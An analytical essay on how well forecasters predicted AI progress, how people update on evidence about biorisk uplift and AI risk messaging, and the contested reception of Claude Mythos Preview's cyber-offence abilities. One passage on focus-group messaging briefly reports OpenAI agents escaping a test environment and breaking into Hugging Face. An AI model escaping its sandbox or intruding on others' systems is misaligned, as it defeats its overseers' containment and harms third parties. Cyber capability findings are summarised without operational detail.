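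Checking forecasts early, however, makes people seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do. If someone predicts that AI will reach 50% on a test by December, a score of 60% in June already shows that the forecast was too low, but a score of 40% in June doesn't show that it was too high, because AI may still reach 50% by December. A reviewer halfway through the year can therefore find many forecasts that were too low and hardly any that were too high. This affects Todd's comparison, Cotra's review and the LEAP time-horizon result. The 2022 tournament is slightly affected too, because its Olympiad question asked for a year and would still be open if AI hadn't won. The AI Digest survey for 2025 doesn't have this problem, since every question ran to the end of the year, and its results are noticeably more mixed.

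### Why the forecasts were too low

The best-supported explanation is that people didn't extend the trend far enough. In the 2022 tournament, the typical individual failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, although the rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Todd describes making a more specific mistake, which was to treat a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as about as much progress as a rise from 2% to 4%. Low scores often multiply instead of rising by a fixed number of points, so a score that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to go later from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%.

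But forecasters have to decide which trend to extend. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a rate halfway between the old pace and the new one. Extending a trend can also produce forecasts that are too high. Some respondents expected the SWE-bench Verified score to approach 90%, because benchmark scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing, but it reached only 81%.

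Outdated starting figures explain perhaps 40% of the miss in the survey's revenue forecast. The question gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, partly based on figures from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The rest of the miss came from the companies growing faster than respondents expected, with revenue rising to nearly five times its starting level in one year.

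Respondents may have given a lower Cybench forecast because they doubted that companies would publish bad news, but that doubt can't explain most of the other misses. If they had thought OpenAI would generally hide dangerous abilities, they should also have expected it to keep its cybersecurity and autonomy ratings low, and they didn't.

People with a strong interest in AI also overestimate some things. The survey's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem, but the figure was about 0.6%. Some who predicted more than 5% thought job losses and safety fears would alarm the public. *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was also too fast on the whole. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. But the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, reports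 that coding agents had improved faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months.

### From test scores to the wider world

Some forecasts have deadlines decades away. In the eighth wave of LEAP, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every job that is mainly non-physical, at no more than five times the cost. If it arrives this century, the experts' median date is 2050. Headlines tend to omit that condition. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century, the date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving would be nearer 2057.

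Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians have yet to confirm the proof, but if it holds, the researchers' median estimate was nearly three decades too late.

So far, people's accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't seem to show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to how much long-term risk people saw. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who thinks human-level machines are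 decades away. They disagree mainly about what benchmark scores mean, so both could predict next year's scores correctly without their views getting any closer.

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most work. RE-Bench, for instance, gives a model one well-defined problem at a time and quick feedback on whether its solution is improving, while real AI research involves enormous programs and many jobs going on at once. A model that beats human experts on RE-Bench might therefore still be unable to replace them. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now. But they underestimated how much people would use AI at work, predicting that it would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.

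Experts expect only a weak connection between AI's abilities and losses from cybercrime. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025. For 2031, the median expert in LEAP's ninth wave predicted $46 billion if AI improves slowly and $70 billion if it improves rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Despite this large difference in ability, predicted losses are only about 50% higher in the rapid scenario. Experts could be underestimating what criminals would do with such systems, or they may expect banks and software companies to defend themselves with the same systems. Even an exact forecast of Cybench's 82% would not show which explanation is right.

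## What happens to beliefs when results are shown

Forecasting records show how wrong people were about AI, but not whether they changed their minds after seeing the results. Researchers can find out by questioning the same people before and after they see a result, or by asking in advance how a particular result would change their answer. The Forecasting Research Institute has used both methods to study estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The experts had underestimated AI in one study and overestimated it in the other.

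### A written test that AI passed early

For the first study, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 different assumptions about what AI could do. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts' median estimate was 0.3% at first, and 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments.

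Most participants in the study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* didn't expect AI to match the top team on the test until after 2030. Because the experts considered the test so important, the researchers checked how well existing models did on it. They found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey.

The two risk estimates also limit how likely the experts can have thought this result was. Suppose one forecaster gives both median answers. Let $p$ be the chance she gives to AI matching the team by early 2026, the date the question specified, and let $r$ be her estimate of the risk if it doesn't. Her overall estimate has to be the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

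$$0.3\% = p \times 1.5\% + (1-p) \times r$$

Since $r$ can't be negative, $p$ can't be more than 20%. If $p$ is 10%, $r$ is about 0.17%. This is only an illustration, because the medians may come from different people, but anyone who gave these answers must have thought early success was fairly unlikely. To be consistent, they should have raised their estimate to 1.5% when they learned about o3.

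Real experts might not do so. An expert who imagines AI passing the test years early may also be imagining faster progress in everything else, which accounts for part of the fivefold increase. Once a model has passed, the expert may decide that the test was a poor guide to danger, which may be correct or just an excuse for not changing their mind.

Another answer suggests that the experts did read too much into the test. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, slightly lower than for the written test. The small difference between the two figures may not mean much. But helping half of all beginners to do the work is a far more demanding standard than answering questions about it, so it should have produced a clearly higher estimate. (With legal and technical safeguards in place, the 1.25% fell to 0.4%.)

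### A practical trial in which AI helped less than expected

The second study concerned an uplift trial, a randomised experiment that measures how much access to AI improves people's performance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of tasks without human guidance. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading mid-2025 models with their safety filters switched off.

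Before the results were known, 77 people predicted what percentage of each group would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
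| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The full group's median forecast for people with AI was 27%, and the result was 5.2%, but part of that error came from overestimating what beginners could do without AI. The median forecasts implied that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, or multiply it by 2.25. If the forecasters had known that 6.6% would succeed without AI, they would have predicted about 15% for the AI group by keeping the same multiple, or about 22% by keeping the same gap. So overestimating beginners accounts for between a quarter and a little over half of the error. The virologists overestimated beginners the most, perhaps because the work is routine to them, although 17 people are too few to say much about virologists in general.

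The trial is also less conclusive about AI than the percentages suggest, because only four of 77 people succeeded with AI and five of 76 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The forecasters' multiple of 2.25 is near the top of that range. But their prediction that 27% of the AI group would succeed was too high, because four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%.

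There were signs that AI helped a little. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis they added after seeing the results estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A journalist could truthfully report either that the trial found no significant benefit or that people got further with AI, and the two reports would probably shift readers' beliefs in different directions.

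Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups found the work about equally frustrating, so general discouragement doesn't explain the difference. People struggling without AI could imagine that it would solve their problems, but people who had it kept running into wrong answers. Experience doesn't always have this effect, since METR's programmers still believed after their own trial that AI had made them faster. But they only had slow work to judge by, and repeated failures in an experiment are a much clearer signal.

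### How much the forecasters changed their minds

Three months after their first answers, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Both times, they estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median in this second study started at 0.3%. The first study's figure was also 0.3%, but its question didn't include the damage, so the two aren't directly comparable. After learning the results, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

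Forecasters can reasonably leave their estimates unchanged after such a surprise, because the question covered accidents as well as deliberate releases, and trained scientists as well as beginners. Suppose someone attributes 0.25 percentage points of her 0.3% estimate to accidents and trained people, and 0.05 to beginners using AI. Even if the trial convinces her that the danger from beginners is half as great, her total falls only to 0.275%. She might also expect the models of 2028 to be far more helpful than those in the trial. Consistent with this, Parry and colleagues found that forecasters lowered their expectations of what beginners could achieve considerably more than they lowered their estimates of the risk.

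It isn't clear how much of the change was due to the trial. The forecasters also saw each other's predictions, and their estimates became much closer together, so some forecasters may have moved towards the group. Showing some of them only the predictions and others only the trial's results would have separated the two effects.

The forecasters would have responded more strongly to a result in AI's favour. They gave a median risk of 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. But after seeing the real results, the median forecaster expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. Before seeing them, the median forecast for mid-2025 models had been 27%.

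The forecasters may have overcorrected. Half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, but if the true success rate were 7%, a trial of the same size could easily produce two to nine successes, or about 3% to 12%. Four successes in one trial are a weak basis for predicting what AI will do for beginners five years later, especially when the models have changed so much since. But better models may not help someone with poor manual skills. Until someone repeats the trial with newer models, there will be little evidence that either the old forecast or the new one is right about the systems of late 2026.

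### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

Experts expected too little of AI on the written test and too much in the practical trial, so accurate results raised their estimates for the test and lowered them for the trial. Both errors make sense if people underestimate how well models answer questions but overestimate how much those answers help. On the written test, an expert had already described the problem, and the model only had to answer. In the trial, beginners had to notice that something was wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and then carry out a good one by hand. Hong and colleagues found that participants often struggled to get accurate answers from the models about their particular problem.

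The same pattern appeared in METR's first trial with programmers, where outside experts wrongly expected AI to save time. But both trials used models from 2025, and METR thinks its finding about programmers no longer held by early 2026. Forecasters who learn from such trials to always expect little practical help from AI could soon underestimate it.

Which result people see therefore matters a great deal. Someone who hears only about o3's score has reason to think AI is more dangerous than before, while someone who hears only about the trial has reason to think it is less dangerous. Both results are accurate, but people can go wrong by using one to answer a question about the other, for example by concluding from the trial that o3 knew little virology.

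### Changing minds with words

The public seldom reads test results. People are more likely to come across someone's account of what AI can do or why it is dangerous, and such accounts can change their survey answers within an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, who also gave the talk, heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

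Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answers, six lowered them, and 54 did not change them.

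People who said they had known little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who had just heard several new arguments might have concluded that they hadn't known much before, which alone would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

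Without a control group, the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in a room full of worried people. The audience was also unusual in starting at 50%, while a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked a similar question found a median of 5%. And although the host raised counterarguments, the audience came to hear a case for alarm rather than the results of a test.

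The choice of words may matter less than the arguments. Critics have long complained that describing AI in human terms, such as saying it "thinks" or "decides", makes people overestimate it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao et al., 2026) tested this on 815 Americans. Four groups read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Articles on the same topic differed only in wording, with one version mentioning how models "think" and the other "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read articles about AI catastrophes. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about topics such as losing control of AI, AI replacing workers, and whether testing can make AI safe.

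The researchers used Bayes factors, which show how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than another. If someone initially thought an effect and no effect were equally likely, a Bayes factor of 37 in favour of an effect would make them about 97% confident that there was one. When the researchers pooled both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between human and neutral wording on 12 of 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, which concerned whether AI would match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. There was also weak evidence of an effect on that measure among people who read about language models, but one weak result out of 13 could easily be chance.

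After reading the catastrophe articles, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, so the shift was almost certainly real, though this number doesn't measure how large it was. Readers also became less confident in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37, but this finding is less secure because the two surveys asked different questions about testing. The evidence on whether the articles changed people's fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive, possibly because many Americans already had that fear before reading them.

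Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a single reading session can't settle whether years of hearing that chatbots "think" affect people. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found a larger effect from portraying models as companions, in an experiment where 470 people watched either a short video about language models or no video. That portrayal suggests a relationship with the user, which is a bigger change than replacing one verb with another.

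A concrete incident may persuade people who distrust predictions. In July 2026, Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, told focus groups of conservatives and liberals that the heads of AI companies had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a sizable effect on both groups. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, which may help explain why national polls on losing control of AI hardly moved over the summer. The comparison between the two scripts is weak evidence, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, didn't assign people to the two versions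 at random and gives no figures.

### Randomised trials with the public

Ideally, researchers would measure how test results affect the public's beliefs by showing a randomly chosen group a benchmark score, a demonstration or an agent at work, and comparing the group's beliefs with those of people who had seen nothing. Few such trials have been found, and none showed ordinary people an agent completing a long task.

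*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to this question, by Anelli and colleagues (2025). Workers watched videos of a language model doing the task that took up most of their own job. Afterwards, their support for restrictions such as a tax on automation changed, but their support for traditional redistribution didn't. The videos were specific to each occupation, so workers could see how the results related to their jobs, whereas an accountant may see no connection between her work and a benchmark score in competition mathematics. However, the change in policy views doesn't show whether the workers' beliefs about the model's abilities became more accurate.

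Trying a chatbot can make people like AI more without making them feel threatened by it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) asked 1,041 British adults to do three office tasks in July 2023, half of them with ChatGPT. Those who used it were no more worried about their own jobs than those who didn't, and they were more likely to think AI would benefit society and less likely to consider it a threat to humanity. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people fear for their jobs and turn them against AI. The result suggests that experience itself accounts for some of the enthusiasm that Annenberg found among heavy users. However, all the participants already had a ChatGPT account, and the chatbot was much weaker than today's.

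Forecasts seem to have less effect than demonstrations. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of their 2,440 American participants that AI might replace many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Any of these forecasts made people somewhat more worried about unemployment, but nearer dates generally didn't worry them more than distant ones. The survey took place in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Participants may not have believed the nearer dates, because 2026 was less than two years away and few people had seen an AI do anyone's job.

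Political messages had a clearer effect in Battiston's own experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A pessimistic statement about AI and automation increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one reduced it by 2.6 points. People responded more to the message that went against their initial view, probably because it contained something they hadn't already taken into account. If test results work in the same way, a chart of rapid progress will change sceptics' minds more than enthusiasts', and a trial like Hong's will change enthusiasts' minds more.

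Even when people learn how accurate an AI is, they may not use the information. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), some participants were told the accuracy of an AI that gave them recommendations, and others weren't. Afterwards, both groups gave nearly the same estimate of its overall accuracy, 68.2 and 67.0 out of 100. The information improved participants' knowledge of how reliable particular recommendations were, but didn't meaningfully change how far they followed them.

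Employers behaved similarly when they learned how much of various white-collar jobs software could automate. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), this information changed their beliefs and raised their plans to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on their hiring plans or on the vacancies they advertised over the following months. They may have expected AI to work alongside their staff, or they may have found it easier to say they would adopt AI than to operate with fewer people.

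## Cyber offence and the reception of Claude Mythos Preview

Employers who learned how much of a job software could do hardly changed their hiring plans. Officials responded much faster in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because of its cyber-offence capabilities. Over the next two months, a government institute tested the model, security experts disputed Anthropic's account, and Epoch AI tried to work out how far each side was right.

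### Anthropic's claims and the official response

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Developers had already patched both.

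Anthropic expected other AI systems to have similar abilities soon, with possibly severe consequences for economies and national security. It therefore gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software first. It also promised up to $100 million in free use.

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest American banks. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting themselves. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting three days later, and the Bank of England was planning one. None of Anthropic's examples concerned a bank's own systems.

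These meetings took place before most outsiders had any independent evidence about the model, but they don't show that officials believed everything Anthropic said. The company had been discussing the model with the US government before the announcement, so officials may have known more than the public. Regulators also have reason to prepare for an attack they think is unlikely if it could bring down several banks at once.

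Some of the press went further than Anthropic. In a *New York Times* column quoted in Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Thomas Friedman called the decision to hold the model back a "terrifying warning sign". He wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system. Anthropic had claimed that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but it had not shown that a criminal with no expertise could use it to shut down a power grid.

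### What the AI Security Institute found

AISI soon published independent results. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which each test one skill in isolation. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level.

A real attack requires many such skills in sequence, as does The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, completing it in 3 of 10 runs and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Its main advantage was that it sometimes got past the point where both models tended to stop.

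AISI gave the model network access at the start, so the test didn't show whether it could have broken in from outside. Because the range also had no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, AISI's conclusion covered only small, weakly defended networks. The finding was still significant because many real organisations have weak defences, but it didn't support Friedman's claim about "any major infrastructure system".

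AISI later received a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to compare models precisely. Two models that each had a true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

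The same post describes a longer trend in the time horizon for cyber tasks, which AISI estimates at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could no longer say by how much, because it had only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

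### Doubts about the announcement

Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on computer security, called the launch "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026) and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. People often cited him as a sceptic, but in the same post he accepted that the new models could write working exploits without human help. He also said that those who were panicking were right about the problem, though not necessarily about its timing.

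Schneier disputed that Mythos was special. AISLE, a security company, had reproduced Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. In an interview that month, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026), he said the evidence so far was that Mythos "might not be" a step change.

The computer scientist Cal Newport thought many readers had wrongly assumed that the ability to find and exploit software flaws was new. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known flaws it was given, and Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown ones. Newport therefore asked how much better Mythos was. It scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, an improvement he called "solid incremental progress".

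This comparison is less helpful to Newport than it looks. A rise from 66.6% to 83.1% roughly halves the failure rate, from 33.4% to 16.9%, and scores can't keep rising by 16 points once they are near the top. On the other hand, Opus 4.6's score of 66.6% may have been too low. Epoch AI later used 74% for that model on CyberGym, the benchmark Anthropic had featured in its announcement. That would reduce the gap to about nine points.

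Both Schneier and Newport relied on AISLE's experiment, which gave the models a much easier task than the one Anthropic had described. AISLE showed each model the part of the program that contained the flaw, often with a hint. AISLE acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and one of Newport's readers quoted that passage beneath his article. The same reader pointed out that Newport had counted the experiment twice, attributing it once to AISLE's Stanislav Fort and once to the head of Hugging Face, who had only quoted it.

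An invented example shows why the search matters. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), five of which contain a serious flaw. Two models recognise all five, but one also wrongly flags 10% of the sound functions, or about 1,000, while the other wrongly flags 0.1%, or about ten. If a tester shows them only the five flawed functions, both score 100%. AISLE argues that a good harness can narrow the search for a weaker model, which may well be true, but AISLE didn't test it in its experiment.

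### What Mythos found in curl

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, had direct evidence of how Mythos performed on his own code. Curl transfers data over the internet and runs in billions of phones, cars and televisions. Someone with access to Mythos used it to scan curl's roughly 176,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the report on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

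Stenberg concluded that the hype about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He added that he could speak only about curl, and that any project that hadn't yet used AI to check its code would probably find a huge number of flaws if it did.

Other tools had already found the easier flaws, so even a much better model might have had little left to find. In late May, however, *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) reported twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication in the next release, a record for the project. They probably included the one from the Mythos scan, and Stenberg doesn't say when researchers reported the others. Even so, the scan probably missed several flaws that people using other tools found at about the same time. This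 is good evidence that Mythos didn't make those tools obsolete, though a single scan by a third party reveals little about the most a model can do.

Stenberg thought Mythos was overhyped, but he also described AI as a major change in his work, and his account gives reason for concern apart from Mythos. Curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and most were detailed and well written. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them, and his wife had become worried about his hours.

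### The gap between practitioners and policymakers

Others in the industry agreed that finding flaws was no longer the hard part. *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), a Reuters analysis from 20 May, quotes an experienced researcher with access to Mythos who had been able to find more bugs than anyone could deal with "for months if not years". The hard part was checking them, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. The researcher still considered Mythos an improvement because it found more bugs with less detailed instructions, which lowers the skill a user needs.

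Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, told Reuters there was "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He called Mythos a real technical advance but thought the response went beyond what anybody knew about its effects in the field. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, said most threats still didn't involve AI. Criminals using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, could already complete an attack in under an hour.

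Reuters spoke to only a handful of practitioners, so the analysis can't show what most of the profession believed. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* had described a more anxious mood in April. Security heads and finance ministers may also have been answering different questions. A head of security has to decide what to fix this week, and an attacker who doesn't yet have Mythos is a low priority, while a finance minister has to consider what will happen once many attackers have something like it.

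The absence of a wave of attacks by May was also weak evidence that the warnings had been wrong, because Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations and had warned about what would happen when such abilities spread. There were some early signs of this. On 11 May, Google said it had detected a major cybercrime group that had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a large scale.

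### How Epoch AI reconciled the evidence

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) argues that much of the disagreement came from confusing the ability to find a flaw with the ability to exploit it. A model can have the first without the second. An attacker needs both, but a developer repairing the flaw mainly needs to find it. This is also why Schneier thought AI gave defenders an advantage for now.

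Anthropic bears some responsibility for the confusion. Its announcement mentioned the model's ability both to find flaws and to turn them into complete attacks, but the most striking figures were about the number and age of the flaws. Six weeks later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, on Anthropic's security research site, that the second ability had worried them most. A sceptic who showed that cheaper models could find the same flaws was therefore responding to the part of the announcement that mattered less to Anthropic's researchers.

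To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, the Cyber-ECI. Epoch's capability indices generally assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability $C$, the benchmark's difficulty $D$, and a number $\alpha$ that describes how steeply scores rise with capability:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores, which allows it to compare models that haven't taken exactly the same tests.

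The formula also shows how an easy benchmark can hide a large difference in capability. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and two models have capabilities of 4 and 5. On a benchmark of difficulty 1, they score 95% and 98%, and a reader might reasonably think them about equal. On one of difficulty 4.5, they score 38% and 62%. Many early comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 used benchmarks that were nearly saturated. Newer tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, separated the two models much more clearly.

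Another source of confusion was that Mythos Preview had two versions. Some testers had used an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one in April. People who said the two companies' models were equally capable may have been right about the version they had seen. For example, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI results in which both models averaged about 22 steps on The Last Ones. AISI's figure of six complete runs came from the newer version.

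On the Cyber-ECI, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some of the underlying scores came from AI companies' own tests, including those on one of the four benchmarks where Mythos Preview made its biggest gains. But AISI's ranges were also among those four, so the result doesn't depend only on Anthropic.

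Epoch was much less sure about finding flaws, because no benchmark both measured this ability by itself and could still separate the best models. It looked instead at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 large organisations had published. The total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had just received a large amount of free computing to search for flaws, and more searching finds more flaws even with the same tools. To tell whether a better model or more searching caused the rise, someone would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same code.

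Epoch thought that Mythos Preview was better at discovery probably because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. A model that can exploit a flaw can also prove that the flaw is real. That could matter more than finding extra bugs to someone like Stenberg, who spends days checking reports.

### Which objections survived

Newport was right that AI had been finding flaws for some time, and nothing published since has shown that Mythos was far better at it on an equal budget. He also suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 adjusted to do well on a few benchmarks, but this doesn't fit AISI's results. Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, which AISI designed itself, while Mythos Preview completed it several times.

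Schneier's position hardened over the spring. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), from 8 June, he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers pointed out that the evidence didn't support so strong a claim, because Anthropic had not released the data that would settle it. Schneier also complained about the missing data. He noted that developers had patched almost none of the flaws in Anthropic's progress report, and that the company expected people to trust its account of the rest. AISI's tests provided evidence about exploitation that didn't depend on Anthropic's word, but outsiders still couldn't count or grade the thousands of flaws.

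The practitioners' objection about real-world effects was the strongest, and AISI shared it. By June, nobody had published a test of Mythos Preview against a network with people defending it. Still, Epoch thought that if such abilities became widely available, developers would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly other developers catch up. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's filters, performed about as well on cyber tasks as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026, though it could take longer if Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend.

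### GPT-6 Astra and the December result

Mythos Preview no longer stood out by 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

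Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the benchmark's software flaws might have been in the model's training data. It therefore tested Astra on 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also directed it at a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and turned them into working attacks. This evidence is more convincing than a benchmark score because people rely on such software every day. Still, OpenAI had to judge whether Astra had succeeded against "many" critical systems, and outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

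Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reported more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On its FrontierCyber test, which uses real systems, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, two and a half times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol (34), but failed the other 62%.

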